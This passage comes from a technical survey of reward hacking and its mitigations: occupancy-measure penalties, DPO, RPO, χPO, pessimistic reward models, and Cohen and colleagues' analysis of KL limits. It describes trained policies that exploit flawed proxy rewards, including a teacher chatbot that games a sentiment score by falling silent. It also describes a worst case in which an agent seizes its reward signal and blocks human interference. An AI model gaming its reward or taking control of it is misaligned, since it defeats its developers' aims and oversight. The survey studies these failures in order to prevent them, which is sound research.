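This caution makes the quantilizer slow to improve. If only one route in a thousand is really good, q has to be about 0.001 to choose it reliably, which makes the bound on damage a thousand times the operators' average. The method also needs to treat a whole delivery as one choice. A robot that quantilized each of 200 decisions separately could make some routes 10²⁰⁰ times as likely as before, so the bound would offer no practical protection.

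*When to use quantilization* justifies the approach by arguing that a teacher may leave some failures out of the reward but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This is close to the reasoning behind correlated proxies, where the designer checks the reward against ordinary behaviour.

### Small changes that lead far away

A divergence penalty on individual decisions can also fail. In the glucose task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each dose stays close to it action by action, but the shortfalls add up and push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the difference in occupancy measures detects this, because the reference policy seldom visits those glucose levels.

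Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in every task, whichever standard divergence it uses and however the developer scales it. Their counterexample has a good state that the agent can leave but never return to, and a proxy that gives a higher reward in the bad state. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, and the reference policy leaves the good state with a probability of 1% per step while the learner leaves with a probability of 2%. The KL divergence between them is only 0.004 nats per decision in that state, but the good state's share of the agent's discounted time falls from a half to a third. As the discount factor approaches 1, the counterexample uses smaller exit probabilities for both policies. The divergence per decision then shrinks towards zero, but the good state's share still falls by about the same amount.

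The proof starts with a fixed penalty and then constructs a task where it fails. This rules out a general guarantee for action penalties, but a developer who tunes one for a particular task may still get good results. The distinction also disappears for a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, since no later situations follow. Laidlaw and colleagues expect it to matter again once language models learn from long conversations or tool use.

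### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

The occupancy measures of these policies can't be written down explicitly, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate their ratio with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the learner's behaviour from the reference policy's. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeatedly runs both policies in the simulator and trains the discriminator on equal numbers of runs from each. For each situation-action pair, the ideal discriminator outputs log(ρ^π/ρ^ref). If a pair is four times as common in the learner's runs as in the reference policy's, the discriminator should give it an 80% chance of coming from the learner, which corresponds to an output of log 4.

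Averaging the estimated ratio over the learner's runs and subtracting 1 gives an estimate of chi-squared. The algorithm then subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward of every step, proportional to that step's ratio, and updates the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm:

$$R'=\tilde R-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\cdot\frac{\rho^\pi}{\rho^{\text{ref}}}$$

The estimate was close to the exact ratio in a check on the glucose task. Extreme values caused numerical errors that broke training, so the researchers capped the penalty on each step. They also discarded the highest and lowest 1% of values when estimating chi-squared. The cap weakens the penalty on the rarest behaviour, where chi-squared differs most from KL. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed the results little.

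### Results by task and penalty

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher (less negative) scores are better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
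| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states visited | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared, states visited | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

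Every policy trained on the proxy without a penalty did much worse than its reference policy. Occupancy penalties had the clearest advantage in the glucose and epidemic tasks, where action penalties left the policy about as good as the reference. For glucose, a chi-squared penalty on states and actions together closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. The best epidemic policy closed only 21% of the corresponding gap, so a good penalty can prevent reward hacking without recovering most of what a correct reward would achieve.

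In the traffic task, penalising actions alone worked almost as well as penalising states and actions together, and chi-squared on states alone barely improved on the reference policy. KL on states alone had a good median, but its standard deviation across runs was 22.6, which suggests that reward hacking still occurred in at least one run. Chi-squared did not always beat KL. In the epidemic task, it did better than KL on states and actions together but worse on states alone.

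For the chatbot, chi-squared did slightly better than KL and was much less sensitive to its coefficient. It beat the reference policy at coefficients from 0.0008 to 0.08, a hundredfold range, while KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. When another language model compared the responses with those of the reference policy, the five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of the time. Four of the KL runs did similarly well, but the fifth hacked its reward and won only 12%. The "true" reward in this task was itself a larger reward model, which the researchers did not train on because they found that a policy could hack it too.

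As in the survival-instinct experiments, the main weakness of these comparisons is that the researchers chose each coefficient by the true reward it achieved. This choice can greatly affect the result. In the traffic task, the chi-squared penalty on states and actions scored −1.15 at its best coefficient and −54.35 at a quarter of that value, which is nearly as bad as using no penalty.

A cautious developer might set λ to σ̃, its largest possible value in the theorem, because that is safe for any correlation. With this setting and the chi-squared penalty on states and actions, the glucose policy scored −113.3, well below the reference policy's −72.6. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to a policy that maximises the bound, because training with an estimated divergence evidently fell well short of that maximum. Liu, Sun and Zheng likewise conclude that accurate estimates of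 the occupancy measures are crucial to robustness.

### What stands in the way of offline use

Laidlaw and colleagues leave offline use to future work. They regard offline reinforcement learning as a different problem from their own, because the difficulty there is missing data rather than a wrong reward. A developer who has only stored demonstrations and imperfect judgements faces both difficulties.

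ORPO collects new runs from the learner in every cycle. With a fixed dataset, the developer would have to estimate which situations a policy would reach without running it. Algorithms such as DemoDICE estimate occupancy ratios from a log, but only for situations the log contains. For a language model that gives single responses, the developer can calculate both policies' probabilities directly, and chi-squared preference optimisation uses this to apply the same divergence offline.

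Rare behaviour is a further problem when the log is the only record of the reference policy. If the steps are independent, a log of 10,000 steps has a 37% chance of missing the earlier exploit, which the reference policy uses once in 10,000 steps, a 37% chance of containing it once, and a 26% chance of containing it more often. For a learner that uses the exploit half the time, the chi-squared divergence calculated from the log would be infinite in the first case, about 2,500 in the second, and at most about 1,250 in the third. An online developer can run the reference policy for longer to get a better estimate.

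A developer would also have to derive the penalty coefficient from the log. The correlation r concerns only the reference policy's behaviour, so the developer could estimate it by having reviewers judge a random sample of the log much more carefully than the rest. But if these reviewers repeat the original reviewers' mistakes, they will overestimate r, and the penalty will be too weak.

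## Language models tuned on a fixed set of preferences

A chatbot that gives a single response to each prompt is easier to train offline than a robot, because the developer can calculate both policies' probabilities directly. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, add that the model can write new responses throughout training, since choosing a word only extends the text. Only the human judgements stay fixed. The model can still exploit the feedback, even with a KL term in the objective and even if it writes nothing new during training.

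### From a KL penalty to a loss on stored comparisons

For a prompt x and a response y, the developer wants the policy that maximises the average of r − λ log(π/π_ref), which is the reward minus the KL penalty. A rearrangement gives the answer:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r-\lambda\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]=\lambda\log Z-\lambda D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

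Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities in π* add up to one. Only the divergence on the right depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. The earlier red-light calculation used the same formula for π*.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the same formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log Z(x)$$

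Read this way, any policy is the best one for some reward, and its probabilities reveal that reward up to a constant for each prompt. Nobody can compute Z, which sums over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. Putting the implied rewards into that formula gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

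In this formula, y_w is the response that the reviewer preferred, y_l is the rejected one, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). In papers on language models, λ is usually written β. Training needs no separate reward model and no new responses. Each update raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, weighted by the probability of the wrong choice under the implied rewards. The weight is 0.1 for a pair that the policy already orders correctly with 90% confidence, and 0.9 for a pair that it orders wrongly with the same confidence.

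### Probability on responses that nobody compared

Suppose the delivery company has a support chatbot that can answer a complaint by explaining the delay, apologising or promising a refund. The stored comparisons cover only the explanation and the apology, and reviewers preferred the explanation three times out of four. With λ = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when training has made the explanation three times as likely, relative to the apology, as it was under the reference policy. The loss does not depend on anything else:

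| Policy | Explanation | Apology | Refund promise | DPO loss | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 1.23 |

Policies A and B both reach the minimum, although B promises a refund to almost everyone. B is also the exact KL-regularised optimum for a reward that rates the refund promise 3.4 points above the explanation, and no stored comparison contradicts that reward. In ordinary training with a separate reward model, a mistakenly high score for an unseen response does harm only once the policy finds that response, whereas in DPO the policy's own probabilities determine the score, so the response is already likely.

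*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in general, when the data constrain the policy this loosely, infinitely many policies minimise the loss while giving probability to responses outside the data. In its simplest example, two reviewers disagree about which of two responses is better, and a policy that always gives a third response fits their labels as well as one that splits its probability between the first two.

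Training is more likely to reach some of these minima than others, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave a small recurrent network a tree of three-way choices, three demonstrations to imitate and one comparison between two paths. They then trained it with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared error and a hinge loss respectively. With all three losses, and at all three values of λ tested, substantial probability moved to a few paths outside the comparison. Repeated DPO runs distributed the probability differently.

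DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones. This isn't a fault in itself, because the reference policy has usually already learned to imitate the preferred responses, so almost any movement away from it makes them less likely on average. Rafailov and colleagues found that summaries improved early in this decline and got worse as it continued.

They also connect the problem to overestimated values in offline reinforcement learning. If each word counts as an action, DPO implicitly estimates the value of a partial sentence from the values of all possible next words, including words that never follow it in the data. With a small λ, this estimate approaches the highest of those values, so it has the same upward error as the estimated values of the robot's untested actions at the junction.

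### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation in language models. Human labels were too expensive for this, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the reviewers and labelled the data for a proxy. One formula from that work relates the gain in true quality to d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

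$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. For any a and any positive b, the gain peaks at one value of d and returns to zero at e times that value. Since KL is d squared, the gain is gone once KL reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

The same formula also fitted models trained directly on stored comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They made one pass over the data, using DPO, IPO and SLiC and seven values of λ. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries of 256 other posts with human ones. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. With loose KL limits, the 6.9-billion model performed best after a quarter of the data, and further training made it worse. The smallest model declined almost immediately,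 while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

IPO's advantage may come from its squared error, which sets a target for the gap between the two responses in a pair, so the loss rises again if the gap exceeds it. Most stored pairs have only one label, and DPO's loss for such a pair keeps falling as the gap widens, however large λ is.

A developer could stop training early, but the stored data did not show when to stop. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implied rewards' accuracy in predicting preferences was a useful guide to the win rate. Finding the peak win rate required having GPT-4 judge new summaries. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline after the peak, and may have made it worse, even though long answers are the best-known way to exploit this kind of training.

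These experiments are old and used models far smaller than current ones, but a more recent measurement shows how large the fall can be. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fitted a reward model to stored comparisons of Reddit summaries and trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to maximise its score. With a KL penalty, the policy ended 9.2 nats from the reference policy, and a judge model preferred its summaries to human ones 40.2% of the time. Without the penalty, it ended 192.6 nats away and won 7.2% of the time, compared with 25.6% for a model trained only by imitation. Both runs used the same comparisons and reward model.

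### A reward that learns who wrote the text

A fixed dataset can produce an exploitable reward even if it contains no judgements. Sun and van der Schaar train a classifier to tell an expert's demonstrations from the initial language model's responses, and use its output as a reward. Like ORPO's discriminator, an ideal classifier outputs the log-ratio of the two sources' probabilities. But the expert and the language model differ in more than quality. If the expert opens half of all responses with a stock phrase and the initial model does so once in 200, the phrase alone adds log 100, or 4.6 points, to the reward, whatever follows it.

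To remedy this, they leave the expert's text out of the comparison. They first fine-tune the language model on the demonstrations (behavioural cloning), then train the classifier to separate the clone's responses from the initial model's. Both sets of responses come from nearly the same network, so they have fewer accidental differences. Comparing the clone directly with the expert should work worst, because the two are close in quality and a classifier can use little but style to distinguish them.

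To test these rewards, the researchers used best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. They used GPT-2 for harmlessness and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma for helpfulness, and GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations. The reward built from the clone and the initial model selected better responses than the two built from the expert's text. On harmlessness, the responses it selected won 68% of comparisons with the clone's ordinary output and lost 18%; on helpfulness, they won 93% and lost 3%. This reward did better than a reward model fitted to human preferences on harmlessness and somewhat worse on helpfulness.

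GPT-4 was also the judge in those comparisons, which makes them weaker evidence. A reward for sounding like GPT-4 could raise GPT-4's ratings of the answers without making the answers better. The ranking of the different rewards is more reliable because it came from separate, publicly available reward models.

### Imitation loss as protection against the worst reward

In 2024, Liu, Lu and colleagues proposed RPO, which adds an imitation loss on the preferred responses to the DPO loss. Many developers would try this simply to stop those responses from becoming rare. RPO also has a derivation, in which an adversary chooses the reward that is least favourable to the policy:

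$$\min_r\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{y_w}[r]-\lambda D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\eta\,\mathcal{L}_D(r)$$

The first two terms are the policy's advantage over the preferred responses in the data. The adversary tries to shrink it, but pays through the last term, in which 𝓛_D measures how badly the reward predicts the stored comparisons and η is a weight. For any given reward, the best policy makes the first and third terms together equal to λ log Z, by the identity that led to DPO. Writing the reward in terms of that policy then cancels Z, and the whole problem becomes

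$$\min_\pi\;\eta\,\mathcal{L}_{DPO}(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\right]$$

plus a constant. The second term is the behavioural cloning loss on the preferred responses. (A cautious planner would choose the policy before the adversary chooses the reward, and swapping that order takes further assumptions.)

In the support example, the added imitation loss separates the two policies that DPO could not, since it is 0.79 for A and 3.09 for B. Both parts of RPO's loss are lowest for a chatbot that explains 75% of the time, apologises 25% of the time and never promises a refund. RPO would have ruled out a refund even if it had been the right answer. The guarantee is limited in the same way, because it covers performance only relative to policies that the data cover.

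### Making large probability ratios expensive

Huang and colleagues' chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), also from 2024, changes the divergence instead. The appeal of chi-squared is that it bounds the damage from a flawed reward, as in the traffic and glucose experiments. Let z be the ratio π/π_ref. Repeating the DPO derivation with half the chi-squared divergence added to the KL term gives an implied reward of

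$$r=\lambda\,(z+\log z)+\text{constant}$$

The loss is DPO's with log z replaced by z + log z, so it is almost as easy to compute. The extra z makes the policy respond much less to high rewards. Suppose λ = 0.1 and one response scores a point more than another whose probability stays the same. The best policy under the KL penalty alone makes the higher-scoring response 22,000 times as likely as before, but adding the chi-squared term reduces this to 8.8 times.

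In the support example, χPO's loss still has a minimum at which the chatbot promises a refund 92% of the time, but that policy now implies a much larger reward. If the reference policy gives a response once in a million prompts, a probability of 92% implies a reward of about 14λ under DPO and about 920,000λ under χPO. Assuming that rewards stay within a plausible range can rule out the second reward but not the first. Huang and colleagues use assumptions of this kind to prove that χPO's shortfall against any chosen policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, not on how well they cover everything the learner might write.

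### Lowering the reward itself

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* applies pessimism before the policy is trained, using a procedure called PET. PET starts with an ordinary reward model. For each prompt, it draws 64 responses from the imitating model and selects the one with the highest score. It then adjusts the reward model to lower that score relative to the score of the reference policy's response, while still predicting the stored comparisons. It repeats this with the new highest-scoring response. If the reward model overrates refund promises and the imitating model sometimes writes them, responses containing those promises will be selected and will lose their advantage, because no stored comparison supports it.

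RPO solves a similar contest with the KL term inside it. PET leaves the term out, on the argument that the adversary already supplies the pessimism and that a KL penalty also excludes good policies that happen to lie far from the data. This predicts that a policy trained on the pessimistic reward should do at least as well without a KL penalty. The researchers tested this with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the Reddit summaries:

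| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL (nats) | Win rate without | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The third column clearly shows that, with no penalty, the pessimistic reward prevented a collapse that the ordinary reward caused. The evidence that removing the penalty helps is much weaker. Nearly all the paper's win rates against human summaries are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 test posts, and sampling error would then be about two points on each figure. A difference of 4.8 points could be partly luck, and the best pessimistic policy beat ordinary training with a KL penalty by only 0.6 points.

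The same paper compares PET with the other methods. The second task is to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Its true reward is known and is the probability a classifier assigns to the text being positive.

| Method | Summaries: win rate (%) | Film reviews: true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 25.6 | 89.6 |
| Best-of-n, ordinary reward | 32.0 | 90.7 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 40.2 | 91.8 |
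| DPO | 38.8 | 95.0 |
| RPO | 34.0 | 93.5 |
| χPO | 39.2 | 92.8 |
| PET, then PPO without a penalty | 40.8 | 98.3 |

PET's advantage is clearest on the film reviews. On summaries, it won between 50.1% and 72.0% of direct comparisons with the other methods, so at least one of them did about as well. Neither RPO nor χPO clearly improved on plain DPO, but this is weak evidence against them because their competitors ran the test, used a single small model and had to write their own version of χPO.

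PET's best result came from a PPO policy, but its guarantee covers only best-of-n sampling. Under the theorem, best-of-n sampling with the pessimistic reward does nearly as well as with any other reward, provided the data cover the responses that the other reward would select. Like a quantilizer, best-of-64 sampling can make a response at most 64 times as likely as it was under the model it samples from, so its KL divergence from that model is at most log 64, or about 4.2 nats. The PPO policy in the test was 114 nats from the reference policy.

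The bound is also loose. It shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, but contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 5 and good coverage, the bound needs about 22 million comparisons to be informative at 95% confidence, even if one ignores the variety of possible reward models. The theorem also assumes that the labels reflect the true reward, apart from random noise. If reviewers consistently overrate long summaries, a pessimistic reward model must largely overrate them too, because it still has to predict the reviewers' choices.

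Robots and other control systems need a version of this contest that does not rely on writing new text. In *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Kang and Oh (2025) train a policy against a reward model that minimises the policy's advantage over the logged behaviour. A penalty keeps this reward model close to the one fitted to the comparisons, so that both give similar differences in total reward between logged trajectories. The algorithm also learns from the log how one situation leads to another. Earlier methods with guarantees had to search over every reward and environment model consistent with the data, which is infeasible with neural networks. Kang and Oh prove a bound on the data needed when the log covers whole trajectories well, and report results comparable to those of the best existing methods.

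### What each divergence requires of the data

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, ask how much data a learner needs to come within ε of the best policy. They count the divergence penalty as part of the score and assume that the reference policy produced the data. With a KL penalty of weight λ and a pessimistic algorithm, the number of samples grows as C/(λε), where C reflects how well the data cover the single best policy. They also prove that some such dependence on coverage is unavoidable. For rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy can be e^(1/λ) times as likely as the reference to give a particular response, so C can be very large. At λ = 0.1, the ratio can reach about 22,000.

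With chi-squared and other divergences whose penalty curves upward strongly enough, the number of samples needed grows only as 1/(λε). This requires neither a coverage condition nor pessimism, because the target policy rarely gives responses that the data lack. However, that policy can miss most of the available reward. Suppose one response has a reward of 1, every other response has a reward of 0, and the reference policy gives the good response once in a million prompts. With λ = 0.1, the best policy under a chi-squared penalty gives it six times in a million. A learner that never discovers the response therefore loses almost nothing on the regularised score, but misses nearly all the available reward.

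The KL version of the example is only a little better. The best regularised policy gives the good response about 2% of the time, and missing it lowers the regularised score by 0.002. If the goal is the reward alone, the number of samples must grow at least as fast as 1/ε². For an ε of 0.01, that means 10,000 samples, compared with 100 at the faster rate, ignoring constants.

Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) show in *Beyond Pessimism* that explicit pessimism is sometimes unnecessary with a KL penalty too. They study a game in which two policies write competing responses and the payoff is one policy's win rate against the other. With a KL penalty on both policies, an ordinary least-squares estimate of that payoff gives an error that shrinks as 1/n with n samples, compared with 1/√n for earlier pessimistic methods. The data must cover the equilibrium and every way one policy could depart from it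 while the other does not. As in Zhao and colleagues' work, the error includes the KL penalty.

### Gains that need new comparisons

None of these methods can determine whether an unfamiliar response is good. In the support example, a few comparisons between the refund promise and the explanation would show which is better, but the fixed dataset contains none. Rafailov and colleagues cite several studies in which adding data collected during training was critical to improving performance. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* attributes this to coverage, because a developer who collects new preferences can choose responses like those of the policies that look most promising. The drawback is the cost of gathering custom labels during training.

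One compromise is to train on new text without paying for new labels. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) keep the reward fixed, let the model write new responses, and penalise the squared size of the training gradient instead of the distance from a reference policy. They argue that exploits tend to occur at narrow peaks of the reward, where a small change in the policy changes the score sharply. In one experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics using scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that had the correct answers. Without the penalty, the gradient grew as the true score collapsed. Adding the penalty prevented the collapse.

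The researchers report better results across their experiments than with a KL penalty, and note that some recent projects have dropped the KL term for tasks with rule-based rewards. Their theory does not cover a reward that is wrong over a broad, flat region. A bias that all reviewers share, such as a taste for long answers, could well produce such a reward, and a smaller gradient would not reveal it.

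## A teaching chatbot held close to an imperfect imitator

The reference policy in a KL penalty is usually a model of the people who supplied the demonstrations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a learner can exploit the differences between that model and the people. When they trained a chatbot to play a teacher under a KL limit that looked strict, it learned to say nothing.

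### The silent teacher

The teacher and its student both ran on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. They took turns adding to a transcript until it reached 256 tokens (words or parts of words). A classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the teacher was trained to maximise the total. The reference policy was plain Mixtral. As long as the teacher behaves normally, more positive replies plausibly go with better teaching, so the score is a reasonable proxy.

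The researchers first tried the usual fixed KL penalty on each token. Either the teacher found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the teacher never learned anything. They replaced it with a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats on the total divergence over an episode. For each token, the teacher's network outputs new probabilities and sets how much of the remaining budget to use. The program then mixes the new probabilities with Mixtral's in the proportion that uses that amount. The researchers trained three teachers with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, but discarded one of the 10-nat teachers because it had not learned to earn much reward.

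With 20 nats, the teacher stopped speaking. The student's replies became empty too, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. Silence raises the total reward because empty turns are short. Suppose an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and scores 0.9, while an empty one takes 8 tokens and scores 0.5. An episode then fits either six ordinary exchanges, totalling 5.4, or 32 empty ones, totalling 16. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more turns. Ten nats were too few for the teacher to change the spacing or stay silent reliably, but it still used almost all of them to move towards silence, with moderate success.

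GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first policy named in each row.

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against plain Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against plain Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The reported error margins of two to five points are consistent with a sample of about 300 pairs per comparison. They don't measure how much results vary between training runs, and there were only three teachers at each budget.

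The researchers also doubled the episode to 512 tokens without raising the budget, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, even though a lower average might be expected to make the teacher behave more like Mixtral. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies, and staying silent after that added little. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence rather than the average per token.

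### What ten nats allows

If a behaviour has probability p under a reference policy, a learner that always shows it has a KL divergence of at least log(1/p) from that reference. A learner within 10 nats can therefore always show a behaviour only if the reference shows it in at least one in e¹⁰ (about 22,000) episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral learned from has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to a student. They infer that the trained teacher is more than 10 nats from the people who wrote those conversations, although it is within 10 nats of Mixtral.

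They present this as a guess, and it is weaker than it looks. The calculation applies to a learner that always shows the behaviour, but the 10-nat teacher was only partly silent. If a teacher fell into long silence in half of its episodes, a 10-nat limit would be compatible with people doing so in one in two billion conversations. The silent teachers had a 20-nat limit, which is compatible with a rate of one in 485 million. Mixtral's training text may also contain blank worksheets and damaged transcripts, so even a perfect imitator of that text might have allowed some silence.

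A cleaner test would use a demonstrator whose behaviour is known exactly, such as a program that never stays silent. Researchers could fit an imitator to the demonstrator's output, train a learner regularised towards the imitator, and measure how far the learner diverges from each. The experiment with Mixtral could measure only divergence from the imitator.

### Why a simple behaviour is cheap

The theoretical argument concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. It considers every computer program that might describe how the demonstrators act, and predicts their next action by taking a weighted average of the programs' predictions. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program one bit longer starts with half the weight. Programs that predict the recorded actions well then gain weight relative to the others.

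No finite log can rule out everything the demonstrators would never do. Suppose the delivery robot's log contains no deliveries in snow. One program predicts the operators' ordinary driving, and another predicts the same driving until the first snowfall, then whatever earns the best ratings. Both predict every recorded action equally well, so the log cannot change their relative weights. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth of the first one's weight, however many snowless deliveries the company records.

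A sample from the imitator would almost never show this behaviour, but reinforcement learning can find it and make it common. Nearly all of the KL divergence from the imitator also arises at the start of the conversation. Suppose an imitator assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to a certain teacher never speaking. It must then give any number of empty replies in a row a total probability of at least one in 10,000. Permanent silence therefore adds at most 9.2 nats, whether the conversation has five turns or five hundred. If the imitator instead treated each empty reply as an independent event with probability 0.1, each would add 2.3 nats, and a limit of 10 nats would allow only four.

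The paper's Theorem 1 generalises the snow example. Suppose an event that a short program can recognise happens for the first time. From then on, some policy earns nearly the highest reward that an ideal predictor of the environment expects to be possible, yet has a small total KL divergence from the imitator. The bound on this divergence is the length of the extra program needed to recognise the event, compute the reward and search for a good policy, including a number that sets the target. In the proof, each bit of that program adds at most 0.69 nats. The bound does not depend on how carefully the demonstrators behaved.

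More demonstrations help only by reducing the number of simple events the learner has yet to see, and they do this extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any unbounded increasing computable function. They compare this to driverless cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets. A learner can also wait for such an event, because imitating the reference policy uses none of its budget for departing from it, so the whole budget remains available.

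In Cohen and colleagues' worst case, the agent gets the highest reward by taking control of the reward signal and preventing people from interfering. The theorem shows that where high reward is dangerous, an ordinary KL limit around an ideal imitator may not prevent the danger. It does not prove that high reward is dangerous.

### Close to the imitator, far from the people

A learner can stay close to the imitator and still be far from the trusted person. Suppose the person's coin never lands heads, and the imitator's coin lands heads 1% of the time. The divergence from the person to the imitator is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the imitation is good by the usual measure. If the learner copies the imitator exactly, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the person is infinite, because its coin sometimes lands heads and the person's never does.

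The learner can also produce heads more often than the imitator does. A limit of 0.02 nats would let it raise the probability of heads to about 3.5%, and 4.6 nats would let it produce heads every time. Behavioural cloning doesn't prevent this, because its loss hardly rises when an imitator gives a small probability to something people never do.

Using a different divergence would not correct the reference policy's errors. The chi-squared penalty discussed earlier penalises rare behaviour more heavily, but it still measures distance from the imitator. Total variation distance, which counts only how much probability has moved, does worse than KL. KL at least keeps an action's probability at zero if the reference policy gives it zero probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected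 score, even if the reference policy is the trusted person.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy, which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda had introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three plausible models of the robot's operators give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to waiting at a red light, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to driving on. The lowest values, 0.7 for waiting and 0.1 for driving on, add up to 0.8, and with the remaining probability of 0.2 the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do. In snow, the models' predictions might differ so much that the imitator would nearly always ask.

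A number α determines which models count as plausible. The method ranks the models by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05 and weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, it keeps the first three. A smaller α keeps more models and makes the imitator more cautious.

If the set includes a correct model of the demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A learner's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the first to 10 nats also limits the second to 10 nats. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the demonstrator would never take, so the limit forbids that action. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do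 anything I mightn't do". Because the guarantee is relative to the demonstrator, it also permits any trick for pleasing evaluators that the demonstrator already uses.

The correct model must be among those considered from the start. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about the method, argues that this is less demanding than it sounds, because the imitator can be larger than the demonstrator it models. But α must also be smaller than the correct model's starting weight times the chance of failure the developer will tolerate. If that weight is one in 1,000 and the developer will tolerate a 10% chance of failure, α must be below one in 10,000.

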